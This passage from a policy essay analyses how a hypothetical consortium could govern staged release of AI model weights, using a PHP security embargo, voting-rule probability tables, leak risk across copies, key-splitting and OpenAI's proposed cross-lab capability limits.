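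PHP had also lost time much earlier, after a developer noticed one of the flaws in 2024. The security team considered several repairs, but one would have broken existing software, another made it easier to crash servers, and another required changes to thousands of extensions. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, and the PHP Foundation said the team, which worked by consensus, "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed a lack of resources and the way the team made decisions.

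### Why secrecy works differently for weights

A security embargo ends with a patch, so the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) could tell everyone to update at once, and anyone who did was protected against both flaws. In a staged release, the steward eventually publishes the model it had withheld, and no later update makes the copies harmless.

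Delaying the release therefore helps only if defenses outside the model improve in the meantime. The delay was useful with Mythos because companies could repair their software. Six extra months would be much less useful for a model that helps people make pathogens, because vaccines and better disease monitoring take years. As with GPT-2, a delay also helps little once an outsider publishes a similar model.

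The example consortium should therefore tie each stage to a task and not just a date, because waiting for a date gives nobody a reason to act. If its model were good at finding software flaws, the hosted stage could last until the maintainers of twenty widely used programs had run the model on their code and fixed the worst problems. If the maintainers took too long, the consortium could pay for extra engineers.

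The PHP team had reserved the right to publish early if details leaked or attacks began, which made sense because publication would protect users. With a model, if somebody misuses the hosted version or one member's copy leaks, the next stage should instead wait until the steward has investigated. Waiting is useful even after a leak, though members will say it is pointless, because a copy on an obscure file-sharing site reaches fewer people than an official release with instructions and technical support. The steward could still ask websites to take the copy down and warn the companies most at risk.

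The rules also need to define what counts as evidence of a leak or misuse. With only hours to go, Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about what counted as an attack. The consortium could avoid some disputes like this by naming the person who judges whether a leak or misuse is real, and a deputy for when that person is unavailable.

### How nine members could vote

Suppose each of the nine members has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe and a 90% chance of rightly approving a safe one. If the members judge independently, the voting rule greatly affects how likely the consortium is to approve a dangerous model or reject a safe one.

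| Votes needed for release | Dangerous model released | Safe model released | Dangerous model released if half of each member's errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 87% | Almost always | 69% |
| Five (majority) | 2% | 99.9% | 10% |
| Seven | 0.03% | 95% | 10% |
| All nine | 1 in 2 million | 39% | 10% |

In the top row, the model stays private only if all nine members judge it correctly, and the probability of that is 0.8⁹, or 13%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When each of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. Adding members makes the problem worse, even if all of them are careful and mean well. Chainguard was in this position when it released the PHP fixes early, though the fixes were not themselves dangerous.

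Unanimity has the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic member decides. If each of the nine members independently has a 90% chance of approving a safe model, all nine will approve it only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so the consortium would shelve most of its safe models. Members could also use a veto to bargain over something else, such as their share of the costs.

A majority does better than a single steward with the same judgement, who would release 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. This argument for a consortium goes back to Condorcet's work on juries in 1785. If 100 of 1,000 candidate models were dangerous, requiring seven votes instead of a five-vote majority would prevent about two dangerous releases and block 47 safe ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile if one dangerous release does more harm than about 24 safe ones do good. That seems likely for a model that might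 help with pathogens, but not for a small translation model.

### Why the members would not judge independently

All of this depends on the nine members being independent, and they wouldn't be very independent. They would read the same safety case and the same outside laboratory's report. If the laboratory had missed a way of making the model dangerous, all nine would miss it too. They would also share an interest, because each has paid for training and wants to use the model.

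The last column shows what happens when half of each member's errors have a common cause. Each member still wrongly approves a dangerous model 20% of the time. But one time in ten, the shared test misses the danger and all nine members vote for release. The rest of the time, each member has a one-in-nine chance of making its own mistake. A majority rule then releases 10% of dangerous models. Requiring unanimity, which gives every member a veto, also releases 10%, up from one in two million, and would still block many safe models.

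Members can reasonably share evidence, since they would be guessing without it, but the consortium should look for evidence that can fail in different ways. It could hire three laboratories with different methods and require all of them to clear the model. If each missed a danger 20% of the time, independently, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. The true rate would be higher because the laboratories would share some blind spots. A full attempt at hostile training has already been estimated at $2.5 million, so using three laboratories would cost $7.5 million for one type of danger.

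An easier measure is to have delegates write down their judgement and their biggest doubt before they discuss the case. Otherwise they may follow whoever speaks first, particularly if that person's company trained the model. Delegates can change their minds afterwards, but the chair will know how many had doubts at the start.

### How many copies to keep

A vote only matters if the weights are still private. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of a leak is 2% with a single copy held by the steward and 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, with nine copies. Over a six-month stage, the chances are 1% and about 9%. The 2% is only an assumption. Members' actual security would vary, and the worst-protected copy would add the most risk.

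Separate copies also let a member bypass the voting rule by publishing its own copy if it thinks the others are too cautious. In practice, a consortium with nine copies therefore has the rule in the top row of the table, even if its charter is strict. The charter can make publication grounds for expulsion or a lawsuit, but neither would retrieve the published weights.

This problem was much harder for the PHP embargo. If each of a hundred organisations had only a 0.7% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one did would be about 50%. A participant can also leak by accident, as Calif did with its video. Glasswing avoided this difficulty when it shared a model with more than 50 organisations, because they needed access to the model, not its weights. The example consortium could do the same by running the model on the steward's servers until public release.

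Some members would object that hosted access leaves them dependent on the steward, a dependence that Project Tapestry's design tries to prevent. The steward could give every member an encrypted copy of the weights and split the key into nine parts, so that unlocking them would require any five parts. A member could then lose its copy and its part of the key without exposing the model. Five members could also recover the model if the steward collapsed or refused to hand it over. The steward's working copy would remain a weak point, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them. Tapestry couldn't use this method during training, when each partner needs a readable copy to work on.

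### Would a neutral steward be more careful?

A non-profit steward has no products to launch, so it doesn't lose customers by waiting. This should reduce commercial pressure, but its members do have products, and they appoint the board. A member whose product is ready will want an early release, while one that has fallen behind may raise safety concerns to delay it. These interests partly cancel out in a vote, but they are unrelated to whether the model is dangerous.

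Members will also ask for early access, since that is much of what they pay for. Early access can serve a safety purpose during staged release, because early users can find the model's faults. But the paying members are often not the best early users. If the model were good at attacking software, a hospital network or an unpaid maintainer would need it sooner than a member that sells advertising. Anthropic could include such organisations because it paid for their use with up to $100 million in credits. A consortium would need to reserve part of its budget for the same purpose and let someone other than the members choose the recipients.

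Neutrality probably helps more with credibility. Nvidia signed the July letter in support of open weights and Anthropic did not, and critics can attribute either choice to how the company makes money. That explanation would be less convincing if nine organisations with different businesses delayed a release on the advice of an outside panel. Governments and deployers would also have more reason to believe the consortium's safety case.

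But a consortium earns this credibility only if it might withhold a model. BigScience intended from the start to publish its model, BLOOM, so outsiders could learn little from the release about whether anyone thought it was safe. Many of the obvious candidates to host or join a new consortium advocate for open models, and staff or volunteers may join because they believe in publication. These people can see a delay as a betrayal even when the test results are bad. The founders could promise to publish any model that passes its tests, which would commit them to openness without committing them to release a particular model. They should also decide what members get if a model fails, such as permanent hosted access, so that members don't have to choose between publishing it and losing their money.

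If the members can't agree to publish, the weights stay private, which is frustrating but safe. Deadlock is more dangerous after release. PHP's team couldn't agree on a repair, and the flaw stayed in software that most websites were using. A consortium would be in the same position if it found a serious fault in a released model and argued for months about the corrected version. It therefore needs different rules for different decisions. Release could require seven votes, while the steward's head of safety could suspend hosted access or warn deployers without a vote. The members could review a suspension after, say, 30 days, so that one overcautious employee couldn't shut down the project.

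When nine members share a decision, each can also easily assume that another has checked the evidence. In the dispute about PHP, for example, Lorenc said he had notified the group immediately, Adermann said the PHP team had heard nothing, and neither explained exactly who had been told. In a company, one executive usually has to sign off. A consortium could likewise require one named person to recommend release in writing, and it could publish how each member voted and why. Delegates who know their reasons will be public are more likely to read the safety case before voting.

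Neutrality seems more useful for judging a model than for keeping it secret or acting quickly. A consortium can get most of the benefit by having several independent groups examine the model while one small team holds the weights. This gives the small team a lot of power, so the other members would need the right to inspect its security and replace its managers.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits across companies

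Even a well-run consortium binds only its own members. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

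This would in effect extend the consortium's problem to the whole industry. One laboratory that ignores the limits can undo the caution of all the others, just as one member with a copy of the weights can release them over the objections of eight others. Although the consortium can withhold its weights from a reckless member, OpenAI can't stop a rival from training a model. Laboratories that agreed to hold back their own products would also face the competition-law problem that a consortium mostly avoids.

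OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and anyone with the weights and the test text can repeat the test, so each of the nine members could run it in an afternoon and should get the same number.

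Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

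Kaplan's objection is especially strong for a shared base model. GLM-5.3 had the same base as its predecessor, so both versions would have had the same result under a limit on the base model's perplexity. Yet Z.ai held back the newer version's weights because of its skill in cybersecurity. Perplexity also can't show whether a model knows a lot about poetry or about pathogens. The consortium could still agree on limits in advance, but it should base them on the results of hostile training in biology and cybersecurity.
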